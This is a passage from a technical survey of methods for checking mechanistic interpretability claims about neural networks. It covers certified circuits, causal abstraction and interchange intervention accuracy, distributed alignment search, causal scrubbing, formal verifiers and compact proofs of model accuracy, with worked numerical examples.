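However, their theorem is slightly stronger than their proof supports. It states that a certified component stays certified after the edits, but the proof shows only that the majority vote stays the same. In the example above, an edge could fall from 0.91 to 0.54. Most runs would still include it, but a new certification with τ = 0.9 would abstain and drop it from the circuit.

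Large radii also require deleting most of the data in each run. For the greater-than task, Anani and colleagues report a radius of 50 with 100 training prompts, enough to cover replacing half the dataset. The deletion probability is p = 0.99, so each run keeps one prompt on average, and more than a third of the random subsets would be empty.

### Stable but wrong

The certificate does not show that a circuit is correct. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same 100 edges would have all 100 certified, because each edge appears in every run. The radius could be as large as the user likes, even if the circuit had nothing to do with the behaviour.

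The certificate does not cover accuracy, so Anani and colleagues measured it separately on test prompts. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, certified circuits had 38% to 75% fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG circuits and matched their perfect accuracy. This is good evidence that unstable edges are often unnecessary.

The results for image classifiers are harder to interpret. On a set of difficult photographs, the full network classified 7% correctly, while the certified circuits classified 94% correctly. A circuit that does so much better than the network is not reproducing the network's behaviour. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100%.

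The certificate also holds only for one discovery algorithm with fixed settings. It does not cover switching between versions of EAP; when Méloux and colleagues did this, the resulting circuits shared three edges. It also does not rule out rival circuits or bound the circuit's error on new inputs. The certificates of Hadad and colleagues do bound that error, for a fixed circuit over a region of inputs.

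Even a stable circuit that affects a behaviour may not be specific to it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models. Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs were highly consistent within a task, but removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by about as much as removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent.

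## Claims that a model implements a given algorithm

A circuit identifies the parts of a network that matter for a behaviour, but not what those parts compute. Researchers often want to claim that a model uses a particular algorithm, for example that it adds numbers by carrying a one, as people do on paper. Causal abstraction is a theory for testing such claims. The researcher writes down the proposed algorithm, makes matching changes inside the algorithm and the network, and checks whether the results match.

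### The definition

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues set out the theory in full in *Causal Abstraction* (2025). They treat the network L and the algorithm H as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The network's variables are its activations, and the algorithm's variables are concepts that people understand.

An alignment connects the two. It gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of activations, with no overlap between groups, and ignores any activations left over. It also includes a map from each group's activations to a value of the matching variable. Together these maps form a function τ, which translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. A second function, ω, translates interventions: fixing a group's activations in the network corresponds to fixing the matching variable in the algorithm. The algorithm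 is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Solve(L<sub>i</sub>)) = Solve(H<sub>ω(i)</sub>)

Solve(L<sub>i</sub>) is the state the network reaches under the intervention. The equation requires that running the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

Suppose the algorithm adds three numbers by computing s = a + b and then s + c. A small network has two hidden activations, h<sub>1</sub> = a + b and h<sub>2</sub> = c, and outputs their sum. We align s with h<sub>1</sub>. The base input (2, 3, 1) gives an output of 6. In the source input (4, 5, 8), a + b = 9. An interchange intervention sets a variable in the base run to its value in the source run. This is activation patching, with the algorithm used to predict the result. Setting s to 9 makes the algorithm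 output 9 + 1 = 10, and copying h<sub>1</sub> from the source run makes the network output 10 as well. If h<sub>1</sub> held b + c and h<sub>2</sub> held a, the same swap would make the network output 2 + 13 = 15.

Even a perfect match between a network and an algorithm does not prove that the network computes the algorithm's intermediate sum, s = a + b. Suppose the network's three hidden activations are a, b and c, and it adds them all in one step. We can align s with the first two activations and let the map add them. If c is 1 and we replace those two activations with ones from an input where a + b = 9, the network outputs 9 + 1 = 10, as the algorithm does when s is set to 9. The two agree in this way for every input. The network matches algorithms that start with b + c or a + c equally well. All three are exact abstractions of it because the researcher's map does the first addition.

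### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. IIA compares only outputs, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that it does not account for the algorithm's variables, mechanisms or causal graph.

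Researchers can check every intervention on a small problem. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, so swapping one intermediate variable involves 6,561 combinations of base and source inputs, and swapping both involves 531,441. Their code confirms that the network and the algorithm agree on every combination, which proves that the algorithm predicts the network's output under these swaps.

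A language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so researchers test a sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows how to attach a statistical guarantee to the resulting score. If the network and the algorithm agree on 95% of 2,000 random swaps, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true agreement rate between about 92% and 98%, with 95% confidence. This interval is valid only if the researcher fixed the number of swaps in advance and did not use the same swaps to choose the alignment. Asiaee also gives wider intervals that remain valid when the researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops early.

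The guarantee applies only to the kind of swap the researcher sampled. Asiaee compared a handwritten-digit classifier with a version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The two gave the same answer in 99.0% of trials when each of those units had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

An average interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90% also doesn't show whether the errors are scattered or the algorithm is always wrong about one type of input. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the inputs into those where the proposed algorithm works well and those where it does not, which also helps researchers improve the algorithm.

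### Distributed alignment search

In the example above, one activation held one variable. Networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Suppose that the adding network stored s and c in rotated form:

- h<sub>1</sub> = (s + c)/√2
- h<sub>2</sub> = (s − c)/√2

The model's output is √2 h<sub>1</sub>, which is still s + c. The swap should give 10, but copying h<sub>1</sub> from the source gives 17, and copying h<sub>2</sub> leaves the output at 6. We get 10 only if we swap along the direction halfway between the two axes, because the projection of the activations onto that direction equals s.

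Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such directions by training. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many dimensions to allow for each variable.
2. Rotate the base and source activations with the same orthogonal matrix Q.
3. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Rotate back and let the network finish its run.
5. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's output for the same swap, and adjust Q to reduce the difference.

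The network's own weights never change. Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs of inputs. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a 2026 paper, uses this method to argue that a Llama model uses ordinary base-10 addition to handle cyclic concepts, which wrap around as the months do.

The search for a rotation is a heuristic, because gradient descent may miss a good one. A low score could therefore mean that the model does not use the algorithm, that the search failed, or that the researcher looked in the wrong layer.

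### Causal scrubbing

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed a related test in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. The test changes everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis and checks whether performance is preserved. In the first adding network, the hypothesis is that h<sub>1</sub> matters only through a + b. On the input (2, 3, 1), the test could replace h<sub>1</sub> with its value on (4, 1, 7), because both pairs add up to 5. It would take h<sub>2</sub> from another input ending in 1. If the hypothesis is right, the output is still 6. Parts of the network outside the proposed circuit receive activations from random inputs. In a deep network, the test applies this rule recursively, so every connection carries a resampled activation.

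The usual score is the percentage of loss recovered, where loss measures how bad the model's predictions are:

(baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

The baseline randomly pairs the model's outputs with the wrong inputs. If the original loss is 0.2, the baseline loss 1.0 and the scrubbed loss 0.4, the score is 75%. The scrubbed model therefore keeps three quarters of the original model's advantage over the baseline, on average across the test inputs. The score does not measure how much of the mechanism the hypothesis explains. Scrubbing may improve some predictions and worsen others, and these changes can cancel out in the average.

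A vague hypothesis can also score well. If the hypothesis is that every detail of the input matters everywhere, the test has nothing to replace, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss without explaining anything. Geiger and colleagues add that causal scrubbing never intervenes on the algorithm, so it does not test what the network does when s takes a new value. It is closer to a test of a circuit's faithfulness than to a test of an algorithm.

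### With flexible maps, anything matches

DAS restricts itself to rotations, but nothing in the theory requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
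- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute what the algorithm would output after any swap. The third means that some activation vector makes the network produce that output, and the map can set the activations to that vector. The map then computes the algorithm itself, much as it computed the addition in the three-number example.

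Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are reasonable, but concede that the second and third can fail. The theorem also proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it from limited data. They therefore trained such maps on Pythia language models, using the indirect object task, in which the model must complete a sentence with the right name. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names.

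With a flexible non-linear map, IIA reached 100% on models with random weights. The map also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that cannot do the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. IIA exceeded 80% on a small network with random weights for a version of the paired-shapes task.

One reply is to restrict the maps to linear ones. In the largest Pythia model tested, with 410 million parameters, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in line with the model's accuracy, as we would expect if the maps were detecting something the model had learned. But Sutter and colleagues could not justify this intuition formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

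The restriction also assumes that models store the relevant variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported in August 2025 that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do have such variables. Linearity is therefore a sensible working assumption, but a failed search that relies on it is weak evidence that the model doesn't implement the algorithm.

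Researchers can also test whether the maps generalise. When the training and test sentences used different names, the non-linear maps scored poorly, which suggests that they had memorised names. Another check is to run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the search scores nearly as well there, the score is weak evidence about what the trained model learned.

### Illusions in linear subspaces

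Linear maps can also be misleading, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* using a network that copies a number x. Its hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h<sub>2</sub> + h<sub>3</sub>. The first activation varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. Only the third carries the number to the output.

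Patching from an input of 5 into a run on 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what the network outputs for an input of 5, although h<sub>3</sub> is unchanged. The patch uses the variation in h<sub>1</sub> to activate h<sub>2</sub>, a pathway the network never uses on its own.

They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used DAS to search for a direction that encodes the order of the names, first in an MLP that earlier work considered unimportant for the task and then in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

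| What was patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus the corresponding part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Without that part, the MLP direction loses most of its effect, while the residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP does not move the answer towards the wrong name. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion and the residual-stream direction is genuine.

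Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the same test to h<sub>3</sub>, the direction everyone agrees is genuine in the copying network. Removing the part of h<sub>3</sub> that cannot affect the output lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject h<sub>3</sub> as well.

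That figure depends on not rescaling what remains to unit length. With rescaling, the genuine direction gives 5 again, but so does the supposedly illusory one. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which is better than the genuine direction's result. Either way, the test does not single out the illusion in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the directions' roles.

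On GPT-2, Wu and colleagues read 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure, since the model gets 91.6% of the answers right. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because several components usually contribute to an answer, so a component that shifts the logit difference by half matters even if it rarely flips the answer. Makelov and colleagues' strongest evidence is the result for the whole MLP, which does not rely on the disputed test. Patching along the MLP direction has a real effect on the answer, but the layer does not normally have that effect.

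*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) generalises the problem. Suppose one direction separates inputs into groups by some property, and an unrelated direction steers the output. If the groups are compact and far enough apart, an invertible linear map can join the two directions so that the model appears to implement a rule connecting the property to the output. The result also holds for rotations under stricter assumptions.

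One study trained a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, the trained map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule English does not have. In Llama-3.1-8B, it found a plausible "carry the one" variable for two-digit addition. Yet removing those two dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Other components may have compensated, but the model did not depend much on the variable that seemed to control its answers.

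### Checking the steps as well as the output

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), by Palumbo and co-authors, argues that IIA does not directly test whether the network's internal representations match the algorithm's. It proposes axioms that each allow an error rate ε. The equivalence axioms require the values read from the network's activations to match the algorithm's values after each step. The replaceability axioms require the output to stay the same when part of the network is replaced with the matching part of the algorithm.

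For the adding network, an equivalence test reads s from the activations and checks that it equals a + b. A replaceability test computes a + b separately, converts the result back into activations and checks the final output.

The axioms distinguish errors in single steps from errors that build up across steps. If each of ten steps disagrees with the network on at most 1% of inputs, the whole algorithm could disagree on up to 10%. Palumbo and co-authors regard the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. If the maps may add activations together, the three-number network passes such tests for all three orders of addition.

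### What kind of evidence each test supplies

| Result | Kind of evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on every possible swap | Exact measurement over the whole stated range | The algorithm predicts the output of all those swaps |
| High IIA on new random swaps | Statistical guarantee | It predicts most swaps of the same kind |
| High scrubbing score on new random inputs | Statistical guarantee, if the loss is bounded and the analysis includes an interval | Average performance survives the replacements |
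| Axioms hold on new random inputs | Statistical guarantee | Steps and replacements rarely disagree with the network |
| An alignment from DAS, before testing | Heuristic | A candidate worth testing |
| "The model uses this algorithm" | Heuristic | A judgement based on the other results and on further checks |

An auditor can use the first four results to predict what specified interventions will do. The last claim needs evidence that the model relies on the proposed variables in normal operation, such as a clear loss of accuracy when the researcher removes them.

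## Circuits certified over a whole region of inputs

Testing a circuit on a sample of inputs can miss inputs where it disagrees with the full network. Neural network verification can rule out such disagreements over a whole region of inputs.

### How a verifier works

A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output. The region is often a box, such as all images in which every pixel value is within ε of its value in a chosen image. The condition might be that the network gives the right class the highest score. The verifier proves that the condition holds for every input in the region, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time without an answer.

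Many verifiers rely on bound propagation, which bounds the values each neuron can take, layer by layer. Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This proves that y ≤ 2.5 but not that y ≤ 1.5, although y equals |x| and never exceeds 1. The bound is loose because it allows both terms to equal 1 at once, even though no value of x makes this happen.

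Splitting the region can tighten the bound. For negative x the first term is 0, and for positive x the second term is 0, so y ≤ 1 in each half. We can also bound each term by a straight line in x instead of a constant. Here ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2, and adding these gives y ≤ 1 without splitting. If the condition were y ≤ 0.9, x = 1 would be a counterexample.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false condition. Sound verifiers sometimes give no answer, because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. Splitting on n neurons can create 2<sup>n</sup> cases, and bounds that take less compute may be too loose to show whether the condition holds.

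### Comparing a circuit with its network

Hadad and colleagues use verifiers to certify circuits in two ways. Let f<sub>G</sub>(z) be the full network's output on input z, and let f<sub>C</sub>(z | α) be the circuit's output when every component outside it has the fixed activations α. A circuit is input-robust over a region Z, with tolerance δ, if

|f<sub>C</sub>(z | α) − f<sub>G</sub>(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

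Here the input varies and α stays the same. A patching-robust circuit has to tolerate different patches on a chosen input x:

|f<sub>C</sub>(x | α) − f<sub>G</sub>(x)| ≤ δ for every α that some input in Z produces

This second definition responds to the sensitivity of ordinary circuit tests to the choice of patch.

A circuit can pass a test at one input and fail at a nearby one. Suppose the full network computes x + 5·ReLU(x − 1) and the circuit keeps only the first term. The two agree exactly at x = 1 but differ by 0.5 at x = 1.1, so with a tolerance of 0.4 the circuit is not input-robust between 0.9 and 1.1.

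Standard verifiers examine one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues stack a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both the same input. The combined network outputs both sets of scores, and the verifier can check in a single query whether they can ever differ by more than δ. In the example, separate bounds put the full network between 0.9 and 1.6 and the circuit between 0.9 and 1.1, which allows a difference of up to 0.7. A verifier that tracks the shared input can cancel x and obtain the true maximum of 0.5.

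For patching robustness, the two copies receive different inputs. The full network receives any z in the region and passes the activations of components outside the circuit to the second copy, which receives x.

### Results on image models

Hadad and colleagues ran the same greedy search with two different tests for removing a component. The first checked that the circuit still matched the network on three sample images, and the second required the verifier to prove that they matched for every input in a box around each image. The components were neurons on handwritten digits (MNIST) and convolutional filters, which detect local patterns, on everyday objects (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images (TaxiNet).

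| Dataset | Components in network | Average size, sampled circuit | Average size, certified circuit | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The sampled search took less than half a second on average. Most of the circuits it found failed somewhere in the box, even though the changes to the images were almost invisible. The robustness figures leave out the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

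All the certified circuits were robust because the search requires a proof for every removal. The small increase in size is more informative, as robustness required only 0.7 to 3.3 extra components on average. On MNIST, the certified circuits also contained nearly all the neurons that the sampled search found.

The results for patching were similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or average activations stayed within tolerance for every patch in the region. Certified circuits were again about the same size, but on CIFAR-10 they kept 66 of the 72 filters, and each search took about 90 minutes.

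These are certified bounds, but the digit network has only 10,479 parameters and none of the four is a language model.

### Attention in pretrained transformers

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify facts about individual attention heads in BERT-tiny, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). They ask whether a head's most-attended token stays the same, whether its total attention to chosen tokens stays above a threshold, and how far the entropy of its attention (a measure of how widely it spreads) can vary. Within the input region, every number in every token's embedding can change by up to ε, which ranges from 0.0005 to 0.002.

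Zhang and colleagues get tighter bounds by using the structure of attention. An attention head scores each token by multiplying a query vector by a key vector, and both depend on the input. They represent the score as a polynomial in the input changes, so that shared terms can cancel.

They also use the fact that attention weights sum to 1. Suppose separate bounds put the weights on three tokens in the ranges 0.45–0.70, 0.20–0.50 and 0.15–0.30. These ranges alone allow the second weight to exceed the first, at 0.50 against 0.45. But because the first weight is at least 0.45 and the third is at least 0.15, the second can be at most 0.40, so the first token always gets the most attention.

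The table shows how often the method certified that small changes could not alter the most-attended token. Zhang and colleagues also searched for small changes that would alter it, and the last column gives the share of cases in which they found none. If the certificates are valid, the true share of stable cases lies between the two figures.

| Model and layer | ε | Certified | No change found |
|---|---|---|---|
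| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 small, third layer (one prompt) | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |

The first-layer certificates for the most-attended token come from closed-form bounds. For later layers, the method replaces the earlier part of the network with a linear approximation and needs a bound on the error. It estimates this error from 30 sampled points and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. The error estimate for attribution patching similarly used three points along a path.

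Zhang and colleagues call all their certificates sound, but those for later layers are conditional, because they rely on an error estimated at sampled points, and the error could be larger between those points. For this reason, an attack overturned two of their certificates for GPT-2's next-token predictions, which used a safety factor of 1.5. After they raised the factor to 2, they found no more failures in 450 checks. In a small four-layer test model, a closed-form bound on the error was between 75 and 2,000 times larger than the sampled estimate. Zhang and colleagues take this as reassurance about the estimate, but it may only mean that the closed-form bound is very loose.

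They also examined two heads that earlier work on indirect object identification had labelled as detectors of repeated names. With ε = 0.0005, they certified the first head's target on all 60 prompts and the second's on only one. Inspecting single inputs already gave some sign that the second head was less reliable, since it attended to the repeated name on only 36 of the unmodified prompts, against 60 for the first. They nevertheless present the difference as one that such inspection cannot reveal.

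A head with stable attention isn't necessarily important. In a toy model with two heads, the task did not need the head with the more stable attention. Over 20 training runs, average accuracy under attack was 84.5% after removing the head chosen using the certificates, compared with 78.5% after removing the one chosen using gradients.

### Proofs about circuits, surrogates and rebuilt models

A proof about a circuit can concern the circuit itself, a substitute for it, or a model altered to make the proof possible, and Somani (2026) tries all three in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*.

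The direct proofs concern a transformer with about 8,000 parameters that learned to close quotation marks and brackets. Each task has 128 possible inputs. A solver proved four properties of the extracted circuits, which had three and six edges:

- The circuit chooses the same closing mark as a short reference program on every input.
- Changing irrelevant tokens does not alter its choice.
- For each edge, there is an input on which removing that edge changes the choice.
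- The choice survives any change of up to 0.01 in each number of the final residual stream.

Running all 128 inputs would be enough to establish the first property. The fourth covers infinitely many changes, but it has a simple formula if the model has no normalisation step before its output. Each logit is then a linear function of the residual stream. If the chosen token leads another by a margin m, and their weights differ by w<sub>i</sub> in coordinate i, the lead survives all changes up to ε exactly when

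m > ε Σ|w<sub>i</sub>|

With a margin of 0.06 and weight differences of 2, −1 and 1, the absolute values of the differences sum to 4, so the choice is safe for any ε below 0.06/4 = 0.015.

For circuits that are hard to encode, Somani trains a small ReLU network to imitate the circuit, then uses a solver to check a proposed program against that network. A proof about the network applies to the circuit only if the two match on every input in the stated domain. The check can still expose a bad explanation. A program for brackets passed, but the solver found a three-token input on which a program for closing quotes disagreed with the circuit, even though the two had agreed on every example in a dataset.

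The usual approach of finding a circuit and then proving something about it did not work in a model the size of GPT-2 small. A bracket circuit chosen on 512 prompts was right on 255 of 256 new ones. A later version was right on all 512 of its new prompts, but only by keeping all 144 attention heads.

Somani therefore changed the model. He started from a version with piecewise-linear attention and neurons, removed its normalisation steps, and replaced the attention patterns of two heads with short programs that use token identities and positions. He then retrained only the parts of those heads that read and write information. The final circuit for closing quotes runs from the embedding through the first MLP and one of the program heads to the output. It has all four properties on 1,280 listed prompts, and checking this took 67 seconds.

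The result is a certified bound for the altered model on those prompts. Somani says the bound does not show that the original model's attention works like the program, and reports a counterexample outside the list.

The full model also has ways to reach the answer besides the verified circuit. Before any retraining, it still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly when both of the heads that he replaced were switched off.

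### Certifying the networks that stand in for a layer

Many interpretations of language models come from sparse autoencoders or from transcoders, which use a similar dictionary of features to imitate an MLP. Ladner and Althoff (2026) ask in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* whether these approximations stay close to the model when someone rewords the input.

For each sentence, they chose a target word and generated paraphrases by swapping synonyms or asking a language model to rewrite the text. They recorded the model's activations at the target word and took the smallest box containing all of them. An attack then searched the box for activations that changed the 20 strongest features as much as possible. In GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, roughly 11 of the 20 survived in an average layer when the box came from single-synonym changes, and about five when it came from full rewrites.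 Other models and stand-ins kept more features, but all of them lost some.

Ladner and Althoff's leading example is a request about how someone could culture a sample. After they replaced "someone" with "somebody", the attack removed all four biology-related features from the top eight, which could mislead an auditor who reads those features. However, the attack used a point inside the box rather than the activation that the reworded sentence produces. The box has thousands of dimensions and may contain combinations of values that no sentence produces, so the example shows a weakness of the autoencoder but does not prove that a synonym can exploit it.

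Their certificate bounds the stand-in's largest error in any coordinate. For a sparse autoencoder, the condition is

|h<sub>i</sub> − SAE(h)<sub>i</sub>| ≤ δ for every activation h in the box and every coordinate i

They search for the smallest δ that the verifier can prove, and use attacks to find a lower limit on the true worst error. In GPT-2's layer 1, they certified an error below 1, which is about as large as the changes that adversarial inputs cause in the model's own activations. The certified errors were much larger in later layers. Attacks also found larger errors there, so loose bounds don't fully explain the increase.

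The paper's one formal proposition states that this procedure is sound for boxes and gives how much computation it requires. Ladner and Althoff used the proof language Lean to check the steps they added. The proof assumes that the underlying verifier is sound.

The same calculation shows which features must stay in the top 20. If a feature's lowest possible value over the box is 5, and fewer than 20 other features can reach 5, it always stays. Ladner and Althoff cut the certified error of GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder by about 90% by retraining it, but they could still guarantee only two or three of the original top 20 features. Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed on 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases.

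### The region and the tolerance

The largest ε that Zhang and colleagues used on BERT-tiny is too small for the box around a prompt to contain any other text. The two closest tokens in the model's vocabulary are 0.030 apart in at least one coordinate, which is 15 times that ε. The certificate therefore applies when someone makes small changes directly to the embeddings, but not when a user changes a single word.

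Larger regions give weaker results. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the small box with a region containing five paraphrases, they could certify the most-attended token in only 43% to 57% of cases for one BERT-tiny head and 0% to 57% for the other. On MNIST, increasing the allowed pixel change from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the average certified circuit from 16 of the network's 31 neurons to 29, and a circuit that large explains very little. For GPT-2's original layer-6 autoencoder, widening a uniform box from 0.01 to 0.1 raised the median certified error from 11 to 320, and widening it to 0.5 raised the error to 51,200.

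Ladner and Althoff build each box from the activations of sampled paraphrases, but they don't prove that the activations of every acceptable paraphrase fall inside it. To cover a whole model, they propose proving that each block's outputs fall within the region certified for the next block. They have not yet done this, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 the certified region is about five times too small.

The proof also does not justify the choice of tolerance. The main MNIST experiments compared only the score for the correct digit and allowed it to differ by up to 2. If the network gives the correct digit a score of 8 and the runner-up a score of 7, a circuit that scores them 6 and 7 passes the test but chooses the wrong digit. Lowering the tolerance to 0.5 raised the average size of a certified circuit from 16 neurons to 22. When Hadad and colleagues required the circuit to preserve half of the correct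 digit's lead over the runner-up, it needed 12 neurons, and when they required every score to stay within 4 of its original value, it needed 28. An auditor should choose the condition based on the safety claim, before seeing which condition gives a small circuit.

### Will better verifiers solve this?

Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models, but argue that verifiers are improving quickly and that their method will extend to larger networks as a result. The method works with existing verifiers, which researchers compare in an annual competition. Ladner and Althoff certified a 131,072-feature stand-in for a layer of Llama 3.2 1B, and regard support for further models as mainly an engineering task. Their checks on individual layers took a median of 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

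The case is persuasive for single layers, where researchers can already certify parts of models far larger than the image classifiers. Tighter bounds would probably help most where certificates fall well short of what attacks allow, as in GPT-2 medium. But even a better verifier cannot certify a circuit over a region where an attack has already found a disagreement, so researchers then have to change the circuit, the stand-in or the model, or accept a smaller region or a looser tolerance.

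## Proofs of model performance built from an explanation

Certificates over small regions do not cover most of a model's possible inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead proves a lower bound on a model's average accuracy over all its inputs, using an explanation of the model to keep the proof short.

Without an explanation, we can prove a model's exact accuracy by running it on every input, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. We can also prove that the accuracy is at least 0% without any computation, but this bound is useless. An explanation lets a proof cover many inputs at once, so it can reach a useful bound with much less computation than checking every input.

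### From an explanation to a bound

Each proof consists of a program C, which reads a model's weights and outputs a number, and a theorem about that program. The theorem states that for any weights M′ the model might have,

C(M′) ≤ the average accuracy of M′

Running C on the actual weights therefore gives a certified bound. The theorem is short compared with the calculation, so Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the number of operations C performs.

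The explanation guides the design of C, a program that computes the parts of the model the explanation covers and sets everything else to whatever values would hurt accuracy most, a step Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. If the explanation is good, the rest of the model can't reduce accuracy much, so the bound stays high. A bad explanation lowers the bound but can't make it false, because the theorem holds for all weights.

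Researchers can grade explanations by comparing the proofs built from them. If two explanations lead to proofs of equal length, the one whose proof gives the higher bound accounts for more of the model's performance.

### The largest of four numbers

The main test case is a small transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one attention head and no MLP. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, which averaged 99.92% accuracy on all 16.8 million possible sequences.

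The explanation is that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Each increase of 1 in a number's size multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, almost regardless of which number comes last in the sequence. The 50 gets nearly all the attention in the sequence 50, 20, 31, 12 but only about 53% in 50, 49, 49, 49, so there is less room for error when other numbers are close to the largest. The output depends little on the order of the numbers or on the direct path, which lets the last number bypass the head.

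The first shortcut uses the fact that attention is a weighted average. For any wrong answer, we can multiply the right answer's lead by the total unnormalised attention, which turns it into a sum with one term per number. In 50, 20, 31, 12, let A be the terms for the largest and last numbers, and let g(20) and g(31) be the other two. If we ignore order, then

A + g(20) + g(31) = ½[A + 2g(20)] + ½[A + 2g(31)]

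The brackets describe the sequences 50, 20, 20, 12 and 50, 31, 31, 12. If the model gets both right, both brackets are positive, so it gets the original sequence right too. The program therefore needs to check only sequences made of the largest number, the last number and one other. That leaves at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations, and for each one C assumes the least favourable order. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

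Shorter proofs cannot check every combination of three numbers. The head gives little attention to numbers far below the maximum, so a sub-cubic proof treats them as one group and assumes that the head copies whatever would do the most harm. It computes the direct path's worst contribution separately.

Minimising terms separately can give too low a bound, because each term's worst case may need a different value of the same variable. Suppose a proof needs the smallest value of f + g, where f = y, g = z − y, y lies between 0 and 10, and z is 0 or 1. The y terms cancel, so the minimum is 0. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 − 10 = −10, because it uses y = 0 for f and y = 10 for g. We can avoid this by first adding the average of g over z, which is 0.5 − y, to f and subtracting it from g. The two minimums are then 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to the correct value of 0. Gross and colleagues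 call this the mean+diff trick.

| Proof | Average bound on accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 0.9992 | 2<sup>47</sup> |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2<sup>25</sup> |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2<sup>21</sup> |
| Sub-cubic, without the mean+diff trick | 0.349 | 2<sup>21</sup> |
| Sub-cubic, with the direct path approximated | 0.633 | 2<sup>21</sup> |
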